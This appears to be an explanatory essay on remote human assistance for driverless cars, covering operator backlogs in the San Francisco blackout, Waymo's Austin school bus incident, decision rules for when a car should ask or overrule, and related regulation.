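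*Human Interaction with Levels of Automation and Decision-Aid Fidelity in the Supervisory Control of Multiple Simulated Unmanned Air Vehicles* (Ruff, Narayanan and Draper, 2002) is the most direct comparison of approval and veto. Twelve people controlled one, two or four simulated drones by hand, by approving the software's proposals, or by vetoing them. Approval gave clear performance advantages over both manual control and veto. The sample was small, but the result makes sense because a person with a veto has to notice a bad proposal before time runs out, while a person who must approve each proposal at least has to respond to it.

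Requiring approval also has a weakness, because an operator's approval doesn't show that she found the path clear. In *Management-by-Consent in Human-Machine Systems*, Olson and Sarter (2001) asked 30 Boeing 757 pilots to fly eight simulated descents. Each descent contained a conflict, either within the air traffic controller's instructions or between the instructions and how the aircraft's computers interpreted them. The pilots often missed the conflict, especially under time pressure, and so failed to stop the wrong action.

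When the operator does not respond, the best action may be one that neither design takes. At the lorry, with 60 per cent confidence, the detour has a much lower expected loss than driving round, so the car should wait briefly for an answer and then take the detour. A car that needs approval would wait indefinitely, and one that acts unless vetoed would pull out into the oncoming lane. Engineers therefore have to add the detour as a separate fallback.

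### Where a car can wait

How much harm an unanswered request does depends mainly on where the car has stopped.

| Place | What a long silence can cause | What the car should do |
|---|---|---|
| Quiet kerb | A late passenger | Stay |
| Live traffic lane | A queue, swerving or a rear-end crash | Leave the lane as soon as it safely can |
| Railway crossing | A collision with a train that cannot stop in time | Ask before the tracks, never on them |
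| Ambulance's route | A patient who waits longer for treatment | Clear the way, or let somebody on the spot move it |

At a railway crossing, when the car requests help matters more than how quickly the operator answers. A train may need more than a kilometre to stop, so a car with low confidence in its path across should stop before the tracks while it still has room. It should do the same before a busy junction.

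SAE International's standard allows a stop in the current lane to count as a minimal risk condition. The law professor Bryant Walker Smith, in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, wants the standard to set a minimum requirement. He argues that a vehicle that pauses in an active lane, in a way a human driver would not, may belong at Level 3 rather than Level 4. If the car can't leave the lane until the operator answers, she has become its fallback, even though a Level 4 car is supposed to have its own.

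Most companies told Markey what their vehicles do when the connection fails. Zoox's can pull over by themselves, Waymo's keep driving until they find a suitable place, and Motional's make a controlled stop. Motional added that if nobody can resolve a problem remotely, the vehicle stays in its minimal risk condition and field staff may go out to it. A car in a long queue for help looks just as abandoned from the street, but its connection works, so a fallback that depends on losing the connection will not start.

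In March 2026 a Waymo car blocked an ambulance on its way to a mass shooting in Austin, Texas. According to Axios' *Shooting chaos puts spotlight on Waymo's remote human operators*, the car was picking up a passenger nearby and had stopped sideways across the road while attempting a U-turn. A bystander's video shows the ambulance behind it and a woman pleading with the car to go. About 30 seconds into the video, a police officer arrived and scanned a QR code on the car to reach Waymo's specialists. He got into the driver's seat about 30 seconds later, then took nearly another minute to switch off the automated driving and move the car into a parking garage. Waymo says the episode lasted less than three minutes.

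The ambulance found another route, and the police say the delay had no serious consequences. On a street with no other way through, the patient would have had to wait until an officer arrived who knew about the code and had his hands free. The case also shows that when a car stops across a road, a remote operator should check the camera facing the blocked traffic. An ambulance may be visible there even if the camera facing the car's intended direction shows nothing wrong.

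### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025 a substation fire cut power to about 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco, nearly a third of the utility's customers there, Fortune reported. Traffic lights started to go dark around noon. For several hours Waymo's cars had no notable trouble with them, according to Waymo's January filing with the state regulator. Between noon and 11 pm, 829 of its cars drove in the affected area. Waymo's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, according to the company's *Autonomously navigating the real world*.

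At about 5 pm, requests from Waymo's cars for confirmation that they could cross rose well above the usual volume. Agents fell behind, and cars stood waiting at junctions. At about 5.55 pm, Waymo suspended its service and began to park its cars or call them back to their depots. It had started to recall some at about 3 pm, but only because its own buildings had lost power.

The city's transport agency gives the city's account in *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), which it also filed on behalf of the police, fire and emergency departments. The filing counts 42 reported incidents involving driverless cars between 2 pm and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. The first fire crew to reach the burning substation, at 2.20 pm, had to move a Waymo so that other crews could get in. That was more than two and a half hours before the surge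 in requests, so the surge can't explain every obstruction.

Two emergencies happened during the surge. At 5.14 pm the city sent an ambulance, which encountered a disabled Waymo. Staff called Waymo's hotline for first responders at 5.28 and again at 5.55, and the ambulance arrived 40 minutes late. At 5.32 fire crews set out for a building fire near Grant Avenue. The city sent Waymo and other companies two messages telling them to avoid the area, but a Waymo still blocked one of the crews, and a dispatcher who called about it was on hold at 5.53.

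Dispatchers made 31 calls to the hotline between roughly 3 and 8 pm and spent 2 hours and 36 minutes on them, mostly on hold. One person was on the line for 53 minutes. So while cars waited for agents, emergency workers waited for someone who could move the cars. Stopped Waymos also held up seven of the city's public transport vehicles, one for 41 minutes. Most of the day's reports came between 6 and 8 pm, after Waymo had suspended its service, because refusing new passengers does not free cars that are already stuck.

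Waymo gives a milder account. Its representative said at a hearing in January that stalled cars had obstructed first responders in a "small number of instances", according to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026). Waymo's filing mentions two cars that first responders moved by hand, while the city documented at least four. The city believes its own figures are too low because its staff had more urgent work than writing reports.

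The largest reported count of stalled robotaxis, more than 1,500, is probably a mistake. It comes from SFCTA's *Autonomous vehicle driving in South of Market*, the county transportation authority's summary of a hearing on 2 March. Only 829 robotaxis were in the area, and the authority seems to have mistaken Waymo's count of 1,593 stops for a count of cars. The authority's figure of at least 63 cars that people had to retrieve by hand fits Waymo's data.

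Koopman told Fortune that the cars' software did not seem to have failed. He called the incident an "operational management failure" because Waymo could not help so many cars at once, and said it should have suspended the service as soon as the trouble started. Smith, writing before Waymo had explained itself, suggested three possible causes: the cars had lost their connection, they were rejecting the agents' advice, or Waymo was managing its queue of requests badly. The first was plausible because Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reported that the power cut also knocked out mobile networks. Waymo's later account of a backlog supports the third, though it doesn't rule out the other two.

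The later official record describes the effects of the backlog better than its cause. SFMTA says it can't reliably separate the harm done by the stopped cars from the harm done by the power cut. At the March hearing, Waymo apologised but declined to disclose the ratio of agents to cars, how long the disabled cars had blocked traffic, or when it would have more capacity to respond.

Waymo has added an internal alert for sudden rises in requests about dark signals, and staff can now mark a region as blacked out so that the cars there ask less often. The company told the hearing that it had also introduced a form of triage and given hotline staff more training.

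On 28 April, California adopted new rules that cover some of the same failures, though the state had begun drafting them before the power cut. Some parts take effect later. According to California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), companies must answer first responders on a hotline within 30 seconds and direct their cars to leave an emergency zone within two minutes of a message from local officials. They must also give first responders a way to override the automated system and report when vehicles become immobilised. The announcement gives no limit on how long a car may wait for its own operator.

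Waymo's cars were again part of a gridlock on 4 July, when more than 100,000 people came to see San Francisco's fireworks. ABC7 San Francisco's *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown* (2026) quotes a letter in which Mayor Daniel Lurie mentions reports that the manual overrides "did not work as designed". If those reports are correct, the method that cleared the street in Austin won't always work. *Waymo Receives Approval to Expand Future Service to Entire Bay Area* (Maxwell, 2026) reports that the state's utilities commission nevertheless approved a large expansion of Waymo's service area in August.

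In November, Waymo agreed to pause its San Francisco service ahead of heavy rain and high tides, according to St. Clair (2026), in *SF mayor says Waymo agrees to pause service Monday ahead of storm*. Barmann (2026), in *Monday Morning Headlines*, notes that Waymo's cars had caused traffic backups in floods the week before. A pause keeps cars from getting stranded but leaves people without rides. Smith told ABC7 San Francisco that a ban during major events could work only for a while, because a janitor still has to get home at night and an emergency room technician has to reach the hospital.

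### How a backlog grows

A team of operators can quickly fall behind. Waymo had about 70 agents on duty worldwide in February 2026. The rest of this example is assumed, because the companies would not give Senator Markey's office their request rates. If all 70 agents can answer every request and each answer takes 20 seconds, together they can answer 210 requests a minute, and they fall behind when requests arrive faster than that.

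If 300 requests arrive each minute and the agents clear 210, the backlog grows by 90 a minute. After ten minutes, 900 requests are waiting, and a new one waits about 4.3 minutes (900 ÷ 210) before an agent opens it. If demand then drops to 150 a minute, the agents clear 60 more than arrive each minute and need another 15 minutes to catch up, so the backlog lasts 25 minutes in total.

A manager who watches only waiting times would see almost nothing wrong until demand passed 210 requests a minute. At 200, just below capacity, the standard formula for call centres gives an average wait of less than four seconds if requests arrive at random. Managers therefore have good reason to add an alert based on the number of requests, as Waymo has.

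The example does not reconstruct the power cut. If Waymo's cars had made all of their 7,000 crossings in one hour and sent a request at each one, 70 agents working at this speed could still have handled the resulting 117 requests a minute. The real agents must have been slower, fewer of them must have been free, or the cars must have sent many other requests or sent them in bursts. Waymo's agents also serve other cities, and not every agent can take every request. If 35 agents had been available and each answer had taken a minute, they could have handled only 35 requests a minute.

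The order in which agents answer requests matters as much as the number of agents. In the example, one of the 70 agents becomes free about every 0.3 seconds. If a request from a car blocking an ambulance goes to the front of the queue, an agent opens it almost at once. In order of arrival, it would wait more than four minutes. Smith noticed that some robotaxis in San Francisco were blocking others. Helping the second car in such a line before the first achieves nothing, so the software needs to treat the line as one problem. It should also delete requests from cars that no longer need help, or agents will spend time on cars that have already left.

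A company can also reduce the number of cars in service. Zoox told Markey in a letter that it tracks how busy its operators are and, if necessary, calls in more of them, moves requests to another centre or makes fewer robotaxis available. Moving requests helps when one centre has a fire drill, but much less when a whole city loses power, because the other centres soon reach capacity too.

### When a car should ask

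A request is worth sending if it lowers the total expected loss, counting the operator's time and the delay. Let N be the expected loss from the best action the car can take alone. Let h be the loss from taking up the operator's time, d the loss for each minute the car stands still, W the expected wait in minutes, T the time she needs to answer, and R the expected loss that remains after her answer. The car should ask if

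h + d × (W + T) + R < N

In the lorry example, the car is 90 per cent confident in its path. Driving round alone has an expected loss of 100, slightly less than the detour's 120, so N is 100. Suppose the operator never rejects a good path and catches four out of five bad ones, which she replaces with the detour. Then R is 0.02 × 1,000 for the bad paths she misses plus 0.08 × 120 for the detours, or about 30. If her time adds a loss of 4, and the car loses 20 a minute while it waits 20 seconds for her, asking with no queue has an expected loss of about 40. This is less than N, so the car should ask.

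Each minute in the queue adds 20 to the total for asking, so asking loses its advantage after about three minutes. With the 4.3-minute wait from the queue example, the total is about 126, and the car would do better to decide for itself. At 99 per cent confidence, N is only 10, and asking isn't worthwhile even if an agent is free.

Chow's rule uses a constant penalty for asking, but in practice the penalty rises as the queue gets longer. A check that is sensible for a few dozen cars with idle agents can therefore be harmful for 829 cars in a blackout. Waymo says it set up its confirmation checks out of caution during its early deployment and is now adjusting them to its current scale.

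A car that considers only its own wait will still request help too often. Each request takes 20 seconds of one agent's time, which delays every request behind it by 20 ÷ 70, or about 0.29 seconds. If 900 requests are behind it, their combined delay is 257 seconds, or about 86 in the lorry's units.

A company could use this rule as an excuse to hire too few operators, and it should plan its staffing so that W rarely gets this long. But the rule doesn't require a car to take the risky action when no operator responds, because N is the loss from the best action available. At 60 per cent confidence, that action is the detour, and at a dark junction it may be a right turn or a stop at the kerb.

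A car that requests help less often can also make the opposite mistake, driving confidently into a closed lane when it should have stopped to ask. *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026) reports that the state barred Waymo from its freeways from 11 November after the company's cars had repeatedly entered active construction zones. Nobody has shown that fewer requests contributed to these incidents.

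The formula also depends on how good the operator is at the case in question, which a rule based only on the car's confidence leaves out. Learning to defer is a method that trains software to decide both what to do and when to hand over. *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (Mozannar and Sontag, 2020) shows that if all mistakes are equally bad, the best rule is to hand over when the person is more likely to be right than the software. Suppose the software is 70 per cent sure about an object that turns out to be an empty bag, and operators recognise such objects 95 per cent of the time. It is 60 per cent sure about a shape in low sun, and operators, looking through the same camera, get such shapes right only 55 per cent of the time. A car that used only its own confidence would ask the operator about the shape first, while a car trained to defer would ask only about the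 bag.

*Enhancing the Reliability and Accuracy of AI-Enabled Diagnosis via Complementarity-Driven Deferral to Clinicians* (Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues, 2023) reports promising results from a method that uses past cases to learn when to rely on an AI system's reading and when to rely on a doctor's. On British breast screening data, the method produced 25 per cent fewer false alarms than the usual two readers, missed no more cancers and cut the doctors' workload by 66 per cent. However, the study used old scans with known outcomes, and a scan waiting for a doctor does not hold up traffic as a vehicle waiting for its operator can.

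*Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* (Alves, Leitão and colleagues, 2024) adds limits on how much work each person can take. Its software divides possible fraud cases among nine simulated analysts, allowing for each one's errors and capacity. It reduced the cost of mistakes by 8.4 per cent on average compared with other methods. This is closer to what remote operators need, although simulated analysts don't get tired or rush when the queue grows.

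A competence-aware system chooses both what to do and how much supervision it needs. *Learning to Optimize Autonomy in Competence-Aware Systems* (Basich, Svegliato and colleagues, 2020) describes one that can leave a task to a person, ask for approval, act while a person watches and can step in, or act alone. It learns from people's responses which of these suits each situation, taking into account the burden of helping it. The researchers tested it on simulated deliveries and driving. Such a system could ask for approval at every parked lorry at first, then stop asking once operators had approved nearly all of its paths.

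What a system learns from its operators depends on what counts as a response. If operators approve paths without looking because 900 other requests are waiting, the system will learn that its paths are good and ask for approval less often. The same happens if it acts unless vetoed and counts silence as agreement, even when the operator never saw the request. A company that trains its cars this way should leave out unanswered requests, and probably also answers that came too fast for anybody to have checked the street.

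## What the vehicle does with the answer, and who is responsible

The automated driving system compares the operator's answer with what the sensors show at that moment, then carries out the advice, delays it or refuses it. If the operator approves the path round the lorry just as a cyclist comes past, the car should let the cyclist through and then pull out. If a van is already in the oncoming lane, the car should stay where it is.

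The companies that replied to Senator Markey describe safeguards of this kind. Interiano wrote that an Aurora truck acts on a suggestion only when it can find a safe way to do so. May Mobility's vehicles can reject, adjust or delay a suggested route, and Nuro's can override advice that could create a risk. Motional's vehicles check their surroundings at the moment of the manoeuvre and do not proceed if an object is in the path. Zoox went further and wrote that its robotaxi would not act on guidance that conflicts with reality, even if the operator had worked from an old picture. Tesla described limits on remote commands but did not say what its car does if a command would take it into an obstacle.

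The best public evidence for these claims is a video that Waymo cites in its letter. In the video, an operator suggests a route, but the car waits because it has detected a cyclist who will soon be in the way. When the road clears, the car backs up to make space, then rejoins the road as the operator proposed. Waymo says it tests every software release to check that its cars reject unsafe paths. None of the companies told Markey how often their vehicles reject advice, or how often they follow advice that turns out to be wrong.

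### What a vehicle can check

Nearly all the examples in the letters concern paths and obstacles. A car can check a path well because its sensors measure distances directly, whatever the operator believes, but it is much less able to check a fact it has just asked the operator about.

| Operator's answer | What the car can check | What depends on the operator |
|---|---|---|
| Take this path round the lorry | Whether the path is clear and wide enough | Whether crossing the line is justified |
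| The cones close the left lane | Whether the right lane is clear | Whether the left lane is really closed |
| The school bus's signals are off | Whether somebody is in front of the car | Whether the car may legally pass |

The car requests help with the bus because its own software can't determine whether the signals are on. It can check the answer only against that same uncertain estimate. Its sensors can still keep it from hitting a child they detect, but they can't confirm that it was allowed to move.

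*Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that Waymo recalled all 4,488 of its cars in November, partly because they did not stay stopped for police hand signals. *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis* (Hogan) describes the same problem as occurring at junctions that people control by hand. A car that checks only for obstacles would treat the lane as clear, because an officer's raised palm doesn't block it.

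### The school bus in Austin

On 12 January 2026, a Waymo car in Austin, Texas, acted on a wrong answer to a factual question. The most detailed account is *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) by the NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents. The agency's findings are preliminary.

At about 7.55 am, a school bus stopped on East Oltorf Street to pick up students. Its red lights were flashing, and it had extended two stop arms, the signs that swing out from the driver's side. Texas law requires drivers to stop for such a bus and stay stopped. An empty Waymo coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop. Three cars then passed the bus in the lane beside it.

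The Waymo sent a remote assistance agent the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" Another car went by on the Waymo's right. The agent replied "No", and the Waymo drove past the bus while its stop arms were still out. The car behind did the same, and there was no crash.

Markey's office had wondered whether the agent lacked a US driving licence or had seen an old picture. The agent was in Novi, Michigan, and so was not one of Waymo's staff in the Philippines. An old picture is also an unlikely explanation. The signals were on before the car sent its request and still on when it left, so a picture several seconds old should have shown them too.

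The NTSB has not published what the agent saw. The passing cars may have hidden the stop arms, or a still image may have been taken between flashes of the lights. The agent may also have seen four drivers ignore the bus and concluded that its signals were off. The Star's *NTSB says Waymo robotaxis illegally passed stopped school buses in new incidents* (2026) reports that the passing cars prompted the Waymo's query to the agent, though the NTSB gives only the order of events. If The Star is right, the drivers who illegally passed the bus may have misled first the software and then the agent.

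The wording of the request was itself a problem because it combined two questions, whether the vehicle was a school bus and whether its signals were active. An agent who mistook the school bus for an ordinary bus would have answered "No", as would one who recognised it but missed the lights.

### A different fault from the recall

Waymo had already recalled its cars for passing school buses, but for another reason. *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), from the US road safety regulator NHTSA, describes a case in Atlanta the previous September. The car came out of a side street, stopped for the bus, then drove around its front and down its far side while students were getting off.

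NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which Waymo submitted, traces this behaviour to software released in August 2025. The software could wrongly determine that a car stopped for a school bus was blocking it, and the car would then move out of the way. Waymo updated all 3,067 affected cars by 17 November to prioritise staying stopped. The update fixed this software error but could not correct a wrong answer from a person.

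The violations continued. Audacy's *NTSB investigating another event involving Waymo vehicle illegally passing Austin school bus* reports that the NTSB added an incident on 25 March to its investigation. On 9 November, NHTSA opened a query into whether the recall had worked, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). The query covers 2,895 cars, and most of the incidents happened after Waymo said it had finished the update. Waymo responded that it has received no school bus citation since March, according to St-Pierre's *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo* (2026).

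A lack of citations is encouraging, but a vehicle is cited only if someone catches it breaking the law. Koopman's *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents* points out that most reports come from Austin because its school buses carry enforcement cameras, while reports from Atlanta rely on witnesses. Koopman expected the NTSB's final report to take 12 to 24 months, so its finding on the cause may not appear until 2027 or later.

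### How much one "No" should count

When a car receives an answer to a query about a fact, it can use Bayes' rule to combine the answer with its own estimate instead of treating the answer as certain. An operator should combine her observations with the system's confidence in the same way.

Suppose the car is 90 per cent sure that the bus's signals are active, which is odds of 9 to 1, and agents answer such questions correctly 99 per cent of the time. A "No" is 99 times as likely when the signals are off as when they are on, so it cuts the odds that they are active to 1 to 11. That leaves about an 8 per cent chance that the agent is wrong and children are boarding.

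Suppose that passing a bus whose signals are active has an average loss of 5,000, in the units of the lorry example, and waiting for the bus to leave has a loss of 20. Passing after the "No" has an expected loss of about 417, so the car should wait. It should pass only if the chance that the signals are active is below 0.4 per cent.

| Car's estimate before asking | Chance that signals are active after "No" | Expected loss from passing | Best action |
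|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 8.3% | 417 | Stay |
| 50% | 1.0% | 50 | Stay |
| 10% | 0.1% | 6 | Pass |

These figures are invented, and nobody has published the Austin car's estimate. They show that even a very reliable agent should not always be able to restart a car that has stopped for a school bus. An answer that agrees with the car's own estimate needs much less support than one that contradicts it.

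### Second opinions, replays and cautious defaults

A second agent could help if her mistakes were independent of the first agent's. In the example with a 90 per cent estimate, a second independent "No" would reduce the chance that the signals are active to about 0.09 per cent, and the car could go. But if both agents look at the same picture and the second repeats half of the first one's errors, the chance after two "No" answers is still about 4 per cent, and the car should stay. The second agent should therefore see a picture from another camera or a later one, and she should not see the first agent's answer.

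Requiring operators to watch a replay would address a different cause of error. Flashing lights are easier to recognise over several seconds than in one image, and a replay from before the other cars arrived might show the stop arms clearly. The software could also ask operators first what kind of vehicle it is, and then what its lights and signs are doing. Both steps take longer, but a school bus usually drives away, which resolves the question.

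For this reason, a cautious default seems best when the car meets a stopped school bus. The car waits until it detects that the stop arms have folded in or the bus has left, and an operator can shorten the wait only with strong evidence, such as a clear view of the folded arms. The wait needs a limit because the bus might have broken down with its lights on. After a few minutes, the car could turn round or request help from a senior operator, but it should not pass the bus just because the limit has been reached.

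Companies can also avoid the situation. Austin's school district asked Waymo to stop driving during the hours when students board and leave buses. In a November 2025 email, Topka, the director of NHTSA's defects office, asked Waymo whether it had done so. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that the company would not suspend service because it believed its software fixes were sufficient. Koopman suggests less drastic measures, such as putting safety drivers in the cars or using bus-tracking apps to avoid the buses. In January, the tracking data would also have provided evidence about the bus that did not depend on the car's cameras.

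More operator help is not always a remedy, because help that starts once a car is in a construction zone comes too late to keep it out. After an earlier recall over freeway construction zones, Waymo improved its software and gave operators more ability to help a car that had entered one, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026). Waymo began to resume freeway trips on 25 June. Rivers counts eight closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November, and three more on 9 November.

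### When software may overrule a person

A car that can reject advice needs a rule for when to do so. *CARPAL* (Huang, McGill and colleagues, 2020) presents one for a related problem, in which a person drives and the software takes over to prevent a crash. The rule compares the driver's likely path with a backup path and accounts for uncertainty about both.

The software predicts several paths the driver might take over the next three seconds and plans several safe alternatives. It scores each position on a path with

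r = r(safety) + α × r(intention)

where r(safety) rises with the distance to the nearest obstacle, r(intention) is higher where the driver seems to want to go, and α sets the balance between them. Huang and colleagues set α to 0.1. A path's score is the average over its positions. The software then estimates the mean score of the driver's paths and of the backup paths, and how widely the scores in each group vary. It treats an estimate as certain enough if the variation is below a set limit.

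| Comparison of average scores | Both estimates certain enough | At least one too uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Backup path is better | Take over | Warn the driver |
| Driver's path is as good or better | Do nothing | Do nothing |

Huang and colleagues trained and tested CARPAL on 30 hours of recorded city driving. The recordings contained no dangerous moments, so the researchers created some by stretching drivers' paths by 20 per cent or adding obstacles to the camera images. At the same rate of false alarms, CARPAL caught more of the cases that needed intervention than a method that relied on the accuracy of its path predictions. It also gave fewer false alarms than a method that assumed constant speed, when both caught the same share of dangerous cases. In risky scenes, it improved the average score by 35.6 per cent. However, nobody drove with the system, and the researchers did not measure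 the warnings.

The certainty test has the same weakness as an ensemble, whose models can all give the same wrong answer. If every predicted path is based on the same mistake about where the kerb is, the software may take over from a driver who was right.

CARPAL's rule would probably have let the car pass the school bus. The safety score measures distance from obstacles, so an open lane scores well even beside a stop arm. Even if engineers added a penalty for breaking traffic law, the car's uncertainty about the signals would make its estimate uncertain, so the software would warn the person but not override her choice.

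Leaving the choice to a driver in the seat makes sense, because she may have seen something the software missed and a sudden takeover could be dangerous. But when a stopped car is waiting for remote advice, staying put for another minute is safer. The rule would work better there if uncertainty made the car stay stopped and send the operator a warning, such as "The stop arm may be extended. Check again." This would give the operator a second look and prevent a hasty "No" from moving the car.

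### The Überlingen collision

Aviation settles one such disagreement in advance by giving the machine priority. Airliners carry a collision avoidance system called TCAS, which exchanges signals with nearby aircraft. If two aircraft are about to collide, it tells one crew to climb and the other to descend.

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Tupolev airliner and a Boeing 757 cargo aircraft were approaching each other at the same height near Überlingen in southern Germany. The air traffic controller told the Tupolev's crew to descend. Seconds later, TCAS instructed them to climb and instructed the Boeing's crew to descend. The Tupolev's crew followed the controller and the Boeing's crew followed TCAS, so both aircraft descended and collided, killing all 71 people on board.

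German investigators found that the rules for using TCAS had been incomplete and partly contradictory. International rules now direct pilots to follow its instruction to climb or descend even if the controller tells them to do the opposite. The two aircraft's systems had coordinated their instructions, but the controller could not see the instructions given to either crew. A crew that follows the controller instead of TCAS can therefore cause a collision that the coordinated manoeuvres would have avoided.

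The rule suits TCAS because the system measures what the crew most urgently need to know, the position and movement of the other aircraft. It does not justify always letting a car overrule its operator. In Austin, the car's software was uncertain about the fact in dispute, so it had no better measurement to replace the agent's answer. Companies that run autonomous cars can still benefit from deciding the priority beforehand. A company could decide, for example, that one person's "No" never restarts a car that has stopped for a possible school bus, and the operator would then know that her answer is only part of the decision.

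### Crashes during remote driving

When an operator drives the vehicle remotely, a mistake can take effect before anyone checks it. Tesla allows remote driving as a last resort, at up to 10 mph. Tesla's 2026 filings class one crash, involving a Model Y, as a remote operator collision, and Walford identifies it as report 13781-15395. The classification shows that a remote operator was involved, but not whether her command, a delayed picture or another road user caused the crash. One crash also doesn't show how risky remote driving is, because Tesla has not published how often its operators drive.

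Low speed reduces the danger but doesn't remove it. At 10 mph, a car travels about 4.5 metres a second. Suppose the picture takes 0.3 seconds to reach the operator, she needs a second to react, and her command takes 0.1 seconds to return. The car covers about 6.3 metres before it starts to brake and another 2 metres while braking firmly, or more than 8 metres in all. With the same delays at 2 mph, the speed of Waymo's tool for moving a stopped car onto the shoulder, the car stops in about 1.3 metres.

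The car's own sensors could make up for much of this delay by braking for an obstacle while the operator drives. In its letter, Tesla lists some conditions on remote control, including limits on speed and acceleration, a good connection and a healthy vehicle. The list doesn't include automatic braking, though it may be incomplete. The letter is inconsistent about when control can begin, giving a limit of 2 mph in one place and requiring a stationary car in another.

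### Training and records

Training differs considerably between the companies. Motional's takes about 60 days and includes classroom work, closed-course practice and supervised work on the job. May Mobility's operators train in simulations, then with live vehicles on private roads, then under supervision on public roads. Waymo's agents practise on recordings of real events and must recertify every six months.

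Such practice should include scenes where an operator could easily give the wrong answer, such as a bus that four drivers have just ignored. A good way to find these scenes is to review past sessions regularly, as May Mobility does. When an operator could have handled a session better, the company turns the event into a simulation and goes through it with her.

Working hours also vary. Aurora's specialists work 12-hour shifts, while May Mobility's operators work just under seven hours and take a 10-minute break after every 75 minutes. Companies have not published error rates by hour of the shift, so outsiders cannot tell how much longer shifts affect errors.

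To learn from a wrong answer, a company needs a record of the exact question, the pictures on the operator's screen, the system's estimate before it asked, the answer, and what the vehicle then did. The system's estimate is easy to overlook, but the repair needed depends on it. If the Austin car's software put the probability that the signals were active at 90 per cent, it gave too much weight to one "No". If it put the probability at only 10 per cent, the agent confirmed a mistake that the software had nearly made already.

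Every company told Markey that it keeps records, but the records differ. Aurora starts recording when a specialist opens its tool, and links the session to her account. May Mobility stores each operator's proposals in the vehicle's log and records her screen, but does not keep the raw data it streamed to her, so anyone checking what she saw would have to rely on the screen recordings. Waymo says it logs every interaction and audits the logs regularly.

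An outside audit can check whether a company follows its procedures. TÜV SÜD, a certification company, visited one of Waymo's remote assistance centres in 2025 and concluded that its practices met the industry's guidelines. But meeting the guidelines does not show how often answers are right, and the Austin mistake came after the audit.

Federal crash reports would not fill this gap, since a car can pass a school bus illegally without hitting anything. Markey asked each company for crashes and near misses in which remote assistance played a part. Only Motional answered directly, saying it had none. Waymo and May Mobility claimed confidentiality, and the others gave no list of cases.

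### Who is to blame for a wrong answer

The operator is the easiest person to blame because her mistake is one visible word. Two days after the NTSB published its preliminary account, the trade magazine School Bus Fleet ran the headline *NTSB Determines Human Error Led to Waymo's Illegal School Bus Passing* (2026). The NTSB had not determined the cause, and it still had to consider why the car sent the question, what it showed the operator and why one answer was enough to restart it. The operator made a mistake, but other people designed a system in which that mistake alone could set the car moving.

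NTSB's *Automated Driving Systems Investigations* includes an earlier case with the same difficulty, in which an Uber test car with a safety driver on board struck and killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018. The NTSB found that the driver had been looking at her phone, but also criticised Uber's weak oversight and its failure to guard against inattention. The driver later pleaded guilty to endangerment, while Uber faced no criminal charge. After the Überlingen collision, by contrast, a Swiss court convicted four employees of the air traffic control company, including managers who had allowed one controller to work alone at night.

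Punishing operators can also make mistakes harder to find. Waymo immediately withdraws an agent's certification after a mistake and requires more training before she returns. This protects the public from someone who has misunderstood a rule, but it gives her a reason not to report a doubtful answer that nobody else noticed. Aurora promises not to retaliate against staff who report safety concerns or fatigue. An operator who realises she has just given a wrong answer needs similar protection, because a quick correction might still stop the car.

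### What the law requires

Traffic law increasingly puts responsibility on the company. A 2017 Texas law treats the owner of an automated driving system as the vehicle's operator for traffic offences, even if nobody is inside. A California law that took effect in July 2026 lets police issue a notice of noncompliance to the company when its driverless car breaks a traffic rule. These laws establish who is responsible for traffic offences, but a court may still have to divide the blame for an injury among the company, its contractors and the remote operator.

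California also regulates the people who help the cars. Zoox told Markey that its training meets section 227.38(f) of the state's testing rules, which covers remote operators. The rules California adopted in April 2026 add stronger emergency-response requirements, such as answering a hotline or clearing a street, but these would not have corrected the agent's "No" in Austin.

There is no federal standard for remote assistance, but a regulator can attach conditions to a particular company's permission. Zoox's exemption from some federal vehicle rules expressly allows remote assistance and requires training and reporting. The SELF DRIVE Act, a House bill introduced in early 2026, proposed that companies prepare a safety case, a documented argument that their vehicles are safe. Koopman wants federal tests of how automated vehicles behave at school buses, red lights and railway crossings. He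 also suggests that states adopt something like the penalty points system under which human drivers can lose their licences. The NTSB can only recommend such changes.

The regulation on automated driving negotiated at the United Nations also relies on a safety case, monitoring of vehicles in use, and checks on how the company manages safety. A safety case for a car like Waymo's should cover wrong answers from operators, as in the Austin failure, as well as lost connections.

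Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act comes closest to describing the operator's position. It requires makers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that the people overseeing them can understand the systems' limits, stay alert to the danger of relying on them too much, and override or stop them. For systems that identify people from biometric data at a distance, such as face recognition, it generally requires two competent people to confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it, a second opinion that the Austin car lacked.

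However, Article 14 does not apply directly to self-driving cars. Vehicles fall under the EU's separate approval rules, and the European Commission must take the Act's requirements into account when it adds to those rules. Even where the article applies, it mostly protects a person's power to overrule a machine and does not specify when a machine should pause before acting on a person's mistake.
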